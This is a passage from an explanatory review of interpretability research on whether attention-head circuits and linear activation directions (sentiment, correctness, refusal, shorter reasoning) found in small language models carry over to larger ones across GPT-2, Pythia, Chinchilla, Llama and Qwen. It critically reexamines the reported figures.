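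They also tested what individual heads do. For each name mover, they calculated what it would write if it attended only to a particular name. That name was among the top five resulting predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### How complete the circuit is

When the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages on the three-name sentences, 87% of the log-odds remained. The circuit is largely faithful by this measure, but it could pass this test and still omit a second, redundant route to the answer.

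Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The two behaved similarly when the team removed random sets of heads or one whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 nats, or 87% of the original log-odds. The full model can evidently do the task in ways that the circuit does not include.

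The backup heads make a complete circuit hard to find. Disabling all the name movers reduced the log-odds by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

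If GPT-2 uses this circuit to find the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. Anyone could run this test on a larger model, even through an API. But similar mistakes would be only weak evidence of a similar circuit, since many methods of finding the unrepeated name would fail on this passage.

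Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggests they do something more complicated.

### What would make two circuits the same

A circuit description for one model is a list of heads, such as the ninth head in layer 9. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect the head with the same number in another model to do the same job. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits could correspond:

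| Respect | Question |
|---|---|
| Function | Do components in both models do the same job? |
| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Development | Do they form after a similar amount of training? |
| Relations | Do they interact with other components in the same way? |
| Weight configuration | Do they occupy a similar region of the models' weights or activations? |

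Trott treats a shared function as the minimum, and correspondence in the other respects as further evidence. For example, a larger model with the indirect-object circuit would need heads that copy the unrepeated name. If other heads keep these from copying the repeated name, the circuits also match in the relations between their heads, even if the heads are in different layers.

Comparing lists of components is a poor way to tell whether a small model's circuit appears in a larger one, because the lists vary even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found with differently constructed prompts for the same task. The overlap between their most important connections (the number in both circuits divided by the number in either) averaged between 30% and 66%. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a circuit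 found with one kind of prompt had a faithfulness of 39% on another kind, compared with 93% for the circuit found with that other kind. Circuits from a small and a large model could therefore overlap by only half and still be as similar as two circuits from one model.

Components shared between circuits can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that three attention heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama belonged to the circuits for all six tasks studied, including addition and the indirect-object task. Such heads probably do something general, so finding them in two circuits tells us little about how a model does either task.

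### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott applied two of the criteria, development and position, to heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on. The study used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size there were nine seeds, which are training runs that start from different random weights. Trott gave all 36 models the text of ten English stories, at 16 points in training, and calculated a score for each head:

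$$\text{score}_h = \frac{A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + \dots + A_h(n, n-1)}{n-1}.$$

Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is head $h$'s attention weight from token $i$ to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

The timing was very consistent. In most models, the highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because any two curves that start low and jump at about the same time will correlate strongly, and only a few of the measurements came after step 1,000.

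Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and the scores rose more steeply and peaked higher.

The position of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the random seed differed. Across model sizes, the heads showed some tendency to form in the middle layers. Someone looking for them in a larger model should therefore search a range of layers.

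Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not ablate them to find out what they contribute. The experiment therefore supports a claim about when an attention pattern appears, but the heads' function needs a separate test. The comparison of eleven models on BoolQ gives reason for caution about inferring function from attention, because models with very similar attention patterns often responded differently to the same sentence.

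### The same algorithm in several sizes of Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already tested function and relations. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They used the indirect-object task and three others: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They scored the connections between components with a variant of attribution patching, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

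The smallest model never learned the indirect-object task. In the other sizes, the circuit contained name movers and S-inhibition heads, as in GPT-2. To check that these heads did most of the work, the researchers measured each step of the algorithm separately:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could influence the step}}.$$

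The share would be low if a larger model mainly used some other kind of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and they stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed. This is good evidence that the main steps are the same, although a share of 50% leaves room for much other activity.

The models also differed in how they detect the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model uses only induction heads, while the larger ones also have duplicate-token heads. Some heads reduce the probability of names already in the text. In GPT-2 these heads make the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they make it more likely, because they mostly suppress the name that occurs twice.

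The individual heads changed even within one training run. A name mover in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not suffer. If a developer continued to train the model, a list of heads could therefore become outdated, while a description of the algorithm would still be correct.

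Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. So a small model's circuit is likely to lack some of the components a larger model uses, even when the main steps match.

The Pythia models are a favourable case for finding similarities because they share a design and training data. The tasks were also easy enough for a model with 160 million parameters to perform. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, could give different results. They did not search for circuits in the two largest Pythia models because of the computation required.

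### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied a task that was too hard for the smaller models in the Chinchilla family. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with answers labelled (A) to (D), followed by "Answer: (". The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 32%. It could apparently identify some of the correct answers but not match them to their letters.

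This study has no circuit from a smaller Chinchilla for comparison, so it doesn't test whether a small model's circuit recurs in a larger one. It tests whether the methods work on a large model, and they did. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers provided 80% of the direct support for the correct letter. When the researchers patched the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, they recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

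The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Each letter comes before its answer text, so the letter's position can't hold information about that text. Other heads carry information from the correct text to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to determine which letter to copy. The team did not verify every connection in this account.

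The information these heads use was harder to identify. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference, but when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The heads seem to represent partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D.

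The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for the difference. Their account covers only the last part of the circuit and doesn't explain how the model determines which answer is correct.

The smaller models may have failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected, rather than because of their size. Shao and colleagues have since used such questions to compare circuits in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

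### Predicting a large model's circuit

Looking for each type of head by hand takes a lot of work. Shao and colleagues developed Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment to predict which components of a large model matter from the scores of a smaller one. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, it works as follows:

1. Attribution patching, or a related method, gives a score to each of the small model's 528 heads and feed-forward blocks on some task. These scores form a vector $s$.
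2. Multiplying $s$ by a matrix $W$ gives a predicted score for each of the 700 components in the larger model.
3. A sigmoid function turns each predicted score into a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. The larger model runs on an altered prompt. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its value on the original prompt and its value in the altered run:

$$\tilde A_j = m_j A_j^{\text{original}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{altered}}.$$

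5. Training adjusts $W$ to bring the output closer to the one for the original prompt, while keeping the average $m_j$ low.

The last condition is necessary because setting every $m_j$ to 1 would restore the output perfectly without identifying a circuit. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{700}\sum_j m_j,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two output distributions and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more of the model.

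In this example $W$ has 369,600 entries, and training it requires many runs of the larger model. The method saves computation only if researchers reuse $W$ for other tasks, since each of those needs just the small model's scores and one multiplication.

Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on the test task, on a closely related task, or on every task except the test task. The third option is the most informative, because a $W$ trained on the test task can learn which parts of the larger model matter for that task directly from that model's behaviour, even if the small model's scores contain little useful information.

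To evaluate a prediction, the researchers ranked the components, kept a fraction of them and measured how much of the behaviour survived. If $M(C)$ is performance with only the circuit $C$ intact, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\text{nothing intact})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{nothing intact})}.$$

The final score is the area under the curve of $f$ as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model. Even an untrained, random $W$ scores about 0.25, because any ranking restores full performance once the circuit includes every component. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer.

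### Multiple-choice results above the random baseline

These are the results on multiple-choice questions, along with the scores from applying attribution directly to the larger model:

| Models (parameters) | Transferred | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
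| Llama-3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The reported recovery is the transferred score divided by the direct one. On that measure, a random matrix would get credit for recovering about a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's circuit. Subtracting the random score from both numbers gives a more meaningful figure:

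$$\frac{0.51 - 0.25}{1.02 - 0.25} \approx 34\%.$$

For the smallest pair of Qwen models, the same correction reduces the recovery from 28% to 6%. (The random score was 0.28 for the last pair in the table and 0.25 for the others.)

The result for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llamas looks excellent mainly because direct attribution did poorly on the 3-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.47 compared with 1.02 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The transferred scores are about the same in all three Llama pairs. Transfer can still be useful when direct attribution fails. On addition and subtraction in the 3-billion-parameter model, direct attribution scored 0.26 and 0.25, no better than random, while a matrix trained only on other tasks scored 0.51 and 0.49.

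Each transferred score in the table is the best of the available training settings, and the test set had only 50 questions. The choice of setting matters less for Llama, where matrices trained only on the other tasks achieved the scores shown. However, those tasks included two other sets of multiple-choice questions. For the smallest Qwen pair, a matrix trained only on other tasks scored 0.25, the same as a random one.

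Shao and colleagues also shuffled the small model's scores before applying $W$, which reduced the 3-billion-parameter Llama's result from 0.48 to 0.27. So the method depends on which of the small model's components have high scores. But part of what it learns may be a set of generally useful components, like the three heads that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found in every circuit. Applying $W$ to the small model's scores for a different task would help measure this. If the prediction were just as good, little of it would be specific to multiple-choice questions.

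The method failed on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where researchers know the small model's circuit best. Transfer from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 medium scored 0.22 after training on the task and 0.25 without that training, compared with 1.42 for direct attribution. On the same task, transfer from the 3-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.57 without that training, close to the 0.63 for direct attribution.

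The failure doesn't prove that GPT-2 medium uses a different algorithm. Importance scores don't show what each head does or which other heads it affects, and those were the properties that stayed similar across Pythia sizes. A more direct check would be to test GPT-2 medium for heads that copy names, and then for heads that alter the queries of those name-copying heads.

### Attention design or size

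The weaker results for Qwen raise the possibility that a model's design affects its circuits more than its size does. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues for this on the basis of how models compute attention. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share one set, which saves memory. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%, and counted how many ablations this took:

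| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The middle task tests induction, since the model has to continue a random sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. The last column uses facts that every model in the family knew. For the smallest Qwen, the paper's text gives eight ablations on facts, but its table gives one.

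Within each family, only the induction task takes more ablations as models grow. The counts differ greatly between families, but they are not comparable, because ablating one set of keys and values in Qwen disables all the heads that share it (six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two), while one ablation in Pythia disables one head. If grouped-query attention did cause a real difference, that would be good news for interpretability, because most leading models use it or something similar.

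Counting individual heads changes the result. On the indirect-object task, the Qwen models need six or seven heads by this count and the Pythia models two to five, so Pythia's circuits look more concentrated. On the induction task, six ablations in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could disable as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in the largest Pythia. Only the difference on facts clearly remains, and it depends on which facts are used. When Venkatesh used all the facts that each model knew, the count for the largest Pythia fell from 93 to 4.

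Another problem is that the decisive heads in the two larger Qwen models were in layer 0, the first layer, for both names and facts. Damage there may disrupt everything the model does. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that removing the first layer was catastrophic in GPT-2 and Pythia, while their middle layers tolerated removal well. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) similarly found that the early layers of Falcon-H1, which combines attention with another mechanism, mattered far more than the late ones across several benchmarks.

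*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) includes a control that helps distinguish damage to a specific task from general damage to the model. In a small model, ablating all 16 heads in the first layer cut accuracy on a task from 84% to 13%, but also raised the model's error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Ablating four selected heads cut accuracy to 15% and raised the error only to 1.82, so those four were much more specific to the task. Venkatesh's control ablated a random head in a middle layer and did no damage, but this can't rule out that ablating layer 0 causes general damage.

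However, general damage doesn't explain all the results. In the smallest Qwen, the decisive heads for the indirect-object task were in the last layer. In the two larger Pythia models, ablating all the attention heads in any one layer reduced accuracy on the shared facts by no more than 30%, so these models seem less dependent on their first attention layer than the larger Qwens are on theirs.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. On the factual prompts, Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. The Pythia models could barely do the indirect-object task. Their average log-odds were between 0.29 and 0.55 nats, far below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 using their own sentences.

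Venkatesh's conclusion that the smallest Pythia (160 million parameters) has no working induction circuit also looks wrong. It was based on the model predicting the repeated token worse than chance. But one of the model's heads put 67% of its attention where an induction head should, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads contributing to the indirect-object circuit in the same model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that researchers identified an induction circuit in 2021 in a model with only two layers and no feed-forward blocks. The prompts or the scoring probably caused Venkatesh's negative result.

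Design may still affect circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found differences between the circuits of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. It argues that if such differences persist at 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in Llama 3 would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. To isolate the effect of attention design, researchers would need to train matched models on the same data with and without grouped-query attention. A first step that needs less compute would be to repeat Venkatesh's test with single heads in both families and record how much each ablation affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

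## Carrying an internal direction from a small model to a large one

Two models with different circuits may still represent a property such as positive sentiment in related ways. If so, a researcher could find the direction for that property in a small model and translate it into a larger model's activation space instead of building a new one there. This requires a map between the two spaces, because the models' residual-stream vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, and nothing in training makes the tenth number represent the same thing in both.

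### Building and using a direction

Tigges and colleagues computed several sentiment directions in GPT-2. The simplest was a difference of means, the average activation at positive adjectives minus the average at negative ones. Researchers can use a direction like this as a probe to detect sentiment in new activations. If positive reviews have an average projection of 3 onto the direction and negative ones 1, the probe classifies any review above the midpoint, 2, as positive. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs.

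The same method works for properties of an answer. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a correctness direction from 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they took the activation at the end of the correct answer and subtracted the average activation at the ends of the wrong answers. They then averaged these differences over the questions. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose activation had the highest projection onto this direction.

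### Fitting a map between two models

To fit the map, the researcher runs both models on the same prompts. No labels are necessary. If $x_i$ is the small model's activation on prompt $i$ and $y_i$ the large model's, ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large entries in $W$, which keeps the fit stable when there are fewer prompts than dimensions.

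Suppose both models have two-dimensional activations, and four prompts give these values:

| Prompt | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "We loved it" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "We hated it" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| "This is about food" | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| "This is about film" | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) |

With a negligible penalty, the best map is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0.$$

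Suppose labelled film reviews in the small model have average activations of (1, −1) for positive and (−1, −1) for negative. The sentiment direction is the difference, (2, 0), which the map turns into (0, 2). In the large model, the same reviews would average (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so its own sentiment direction is also (0, 2). The transferred direction matches it exactly, and the researcher has used labels only in the small model.

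Suppose instead that the prompts for the map are all arithmetic problems, with no sentiment. The small model's activations are (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the large model's are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Every matrix of the form

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} p & 2 \\ q & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

fits these perfectly, because $p$ and $q$ are only ever multiplied by zero. The penalty then sets both to zero, and the map turns the sentiment direction (2, 0) into (0, 0). The two models still represent sentiment in corresponding ways, but the prompts contained no information about the correspondence.

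### Sentiment and correctness in 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues tested such maps on 11 instruction-trained models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Using each model as the source for every other gave 110 ordered pairs. They compared each carried direction with the one built from labels in the target model itself, using the formula

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

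For correctness, $E_{\text{carried}}$ is the target model's accuracy with the carried direction, and $E_{\text{native}}$ is its accuracy with its own. $E_0$ is its accuracy with neither direction, when its answer is the candidate with the highest average log-probability per token. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 52% on ARC, a set of school science questions, with neither direction and 78% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction raised its accuracy to 75%, the recovery would be 23/26, or 88%.

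The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. The researchers then added unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction has to read, namely candidate answers to 200 questions from each test dataset, or 256 film reviews. They tested correctness on ARC and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. These are the averages:

| Direction and map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
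|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, general map | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Carried, general map plus task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Carried, general map plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Carried, arithmetic problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, general map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

With task prompts, the carried sentiment probes did as well as the target models' own, which averaged 89.5%. For a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests, recovery rose from 54% with the general map to 102% with task prompts. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

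The general map works better on ARC than its 16% recovery suggests. A random direction picks the right answer about a quarter of the time, far below most of these models' unaided accuracy on ARC, so its recovery is −150%. On TruthfulQA, the models' unaided accuracy is lower, and the random direction's recovery is close to zero. If recovery were measured from the random direction's score instead of the model's unaided accuracy, the general map would average roughly 66% on ARC and 78% on TruthfulQA. The original figures still measure what matters in practice, whether the carried direction improves on the model's ordinary answers. With the general map on ARC, it may not, since the 95% interval ran from −23% to 46%.

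When task prompts were included in fitting the map, the size gap between source and target hardly affected the TruthfulQA results. On ARC, recoveries from the two smallest sources (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. The same two models gained little or nothing on ARC from their own correctness directions, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded them as ARC targets. Transfer to a larger model requires a small model that already has a useful direction for the property.

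Even when the transfer works, it saves a limited amount of labelling. With 200 unlabelled questions, the carried ARC direction was about as good as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. Fitting the map also requires the target's activations, so outside researchers can't use the method on models such as Claude.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues proved that what matters, if two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, is how much the fitting data vary along the direction. Suppose a direction has components $a_i$ along the principal axes of the small model's activations on the fitting prompts, and let $s_i$ be the sum of squared deviations from the average along axis $i$. Ridge regression shrinks each component by a factor of $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$, so the share of the direction's length that survives is

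$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 \left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

This is the coverage score. In the example with four prompts, the activations along the sentiment axis are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so $s = 2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, coverage is 2/2.1, or about 0.95. For the arithmetic problems, $s = 0$, so coverage is zero.

In real models, a map fitted only on arithmetic problems had coverage of about 0.3 for sentiment and correctness. Partial coverage can be harmful because the map may preserve the wrong part of a direction. If positive reviews in the sample are also more often about food, the measured direction could be (2, 2), half sentiment and half topic. The arithmetic map from the example would turn it into (4, 0), which is purely topic. Since researchers usually rescale a carried direction to a standard length, they would have no sign that the sentiment had disappeared.

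The proof also limits the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own:

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is at least 1, and is larger when the true correspondence between the models shrinks this direction more than others. On TruthfulQA, adding task prompts raised average coverage from 0.64 to 0.93. In the best case, where $\kappa = 1$, this reduces the largest possible angle from 50 to 22 degrees.

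Coverage depends on the activations a direction is applied to, so prompts on the right topic aren't enough. The prompts for the general map already included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to the activation at the end of an answer. That direction's coverage on ARC was 0.58 with the general map and rose to 0.83 with task prompts.

Over more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. But when the map's training data stayed the same, coverage mostly didn't predict which pairs of models would transfer well, so it is more useful for deciding whether to add prompts than for choosing a source model.

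The same problem arises when maps are used to translate activations in general. A map fitted on one subject area explained 48% of the variation in the target's activations on new prompts from that area. On the other eight areas its average $R^2$ was −1.94, much worse than predicting the average activation for each area. A single map fitted on all nine areas did almost as well on each area as the map fitted on that area alone.

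Coverage may also explain some uneven results from earlier work. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer have linearly related activations. They used directions from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to steer one with 9 billion. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions that make a model reply in a particular language between models of the same two sizes. The directions for some languages transferred well and others hardly at all, and those for more common languages tended to do better. They fitted their maps on general internet text, which probably produced little variation along the directions for rarer languages.

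### Shorter reasoning in Qwen3 models

The largest jump in model size is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which stays within the Qwen3 family. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often stop to check work that is already right. Vitenko wanted a direction that would make a model continue its solution instead.

Vitenko built this direction with a natural-language autoencoder trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Like the autoencoder in the CHIVE test, it describes activations in words, and it can also rebuild an activation from a description. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait", Vitenko edited the description to predict an ordinary next step. Vitenko then rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions and averaged the differences to get the direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortened the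 small model's output on a standard set of arithmetic word problems by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

Linear maps fitted on text that both models had processed then carried the direction to three larger models. These are the results on 400 mathematics questions, together with the loss of accuracy on 128 harder competition problems:

| Parameters | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change, harder problems |
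|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the outputs 3.5% to 7.2% longer, so the shortening depended on the particular direction. Vitenko had to tune the strength of the push separately for each model. The losses on harder problems may have occurred because more of the checks were useful there, although Vitenko's tests can't separate this from other effects of steering.

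The autoencoder transferred less well. Vitenko mapped activations from the larger models into the small model's space, had the autoencoder describe and rebuild them, and mapped the results back. The rebuilt activations explained 0.334 of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 in the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.632 in the small model. Mapping there and back without putting the activations into words explained 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss came from that step.

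The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. Vitenko compared the small and large models at points where they had received the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. Differences between the descriptions of their activations correlated only weakly with this difference in likelihood, at 0.07 to 0.19. The small model's autoencoder mostly described the shared text, which a researcher could read directly.

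### Mapped directions and random ones

Syed (2026) obtained a much less favourable result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on examples of insecure code, after which they often put code into replies to questions unrelated to programming. Syed calculated the direction for this change by subtracting the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after, over 115 prompts. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of replies with code by between 21 and 51 out of 115.

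Of the 12 directions mapped between models, six also reduced the number noticeably, by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect of the mapped one, and Syed describes the effects as comparable. When the models' own directions were tested, random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Syed therefore could not conclude that the mapped directions changed behaviour by targeting the right property.

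The length of the vectors may be part of the reason. Random vectors hardly affected Llama when they were as long as its own direction, but affected it a lot when they were as long as the mapped directions. The mapped vectors were therefore probably much longer, and a big enough push in any direction may disrupt an unwanted habit. A random push is less likely to produce a specific result, such as choosing the correct one of four answers. Syed also fitted each map on only 115 prompts with a fixed penalty, while Armstrong and colleagues used thousands of prompts for their general map and chose the penalty by testing predictions on prompts left out of the fit.

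*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives more evidence that models from different families correspond. For each of thousands of words, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A rotation keeps all angles the same, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map. Steering towards "dog", for example, should also make "puppy" more likely, and they compared these side effects on about 2,500 other words. In the middle layers, the side effects of a rotated direction had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the target model's own direction. When they shuffled the pairing of words before fitting, the correlation was zero or below.

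This result makes it unlikely that Syed's failure reflects a general lack of correspondence between model families. It doesn't show that a direction for a change as specific as the one Syed studied would transfer.

### Reading a property and changing it

A good probe may not be a good steering direction. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ on average by 2 along each of two axes, but reviews with the same label have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The difference of means is (2, 2). If the axes vary independently within each label, the best linear probe divides each component of that difference by its variance, which gives (2, 0.22). This probe gives the second axis little weight because that axis is noisy, even though sentiment affects both axes equally.

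Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disrupted unrelated text equally. In their main tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

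Sadeghi and Becker also carried both kinds of direction, probes and differences of means, between the models, which gave 12 combinations of model pair and property. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. This gap is less certain than it looks, because the probes were close to a perfect score, where large differences in quality look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in nine combinations. Nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

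Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. Sadeghi and Becker fitted them on neutral text, and the maps explained less of the variation on the truthfulness and sentiment texts (13% to 47%) than on neutral text (48% to 70%). Adding unlabelled prompts from those tasks to the fitting text, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would help show how much of the loss remains. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness and sentiment directions only for reading, so their high recoveries don't show that the directions would steer equally well.

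### Corresponding encodings and different computations

When a carried direction works and random controls fail, the two models encode the property in corresponding ways, at least on prompts like those used to fit the map. They may still compute it differently. For example, one model might judge a review by adding up its favourable and unfavourable words, while another also accounts for negation. Both would reach the same answer on "We loved every song", and a linear map could match their sentiment directions closely, but they could disagree on "hardly a delight". Such differences would be compatible with the much weaker transfer of circuits between Qwen models, and with the finding that models often rely on different sentences of the same prompt.

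A larger model can also use its activations in ways that a map from a smaller model doesn't reproduce. Chen and colleagues replaced the activations in a middle layer of GPT-2 medium with ones mapped from the smallest GPT-2, then ran the remaining layers. GPT-2 medium's error in predicting the next token was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and clearly worse than its usual 2.77.

Armstrong and colleagues used prompts without demonstrations for sentiment and correctness, so their results don't test in-context learning. If demonstrations label favourable reviews "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar", a sentiment direction carried from the small model to the large one could show that both represent the last review as favourable, but not how either arrives at the answer "foo".

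## Mechanisms of in-context learning in small models and in larger ones

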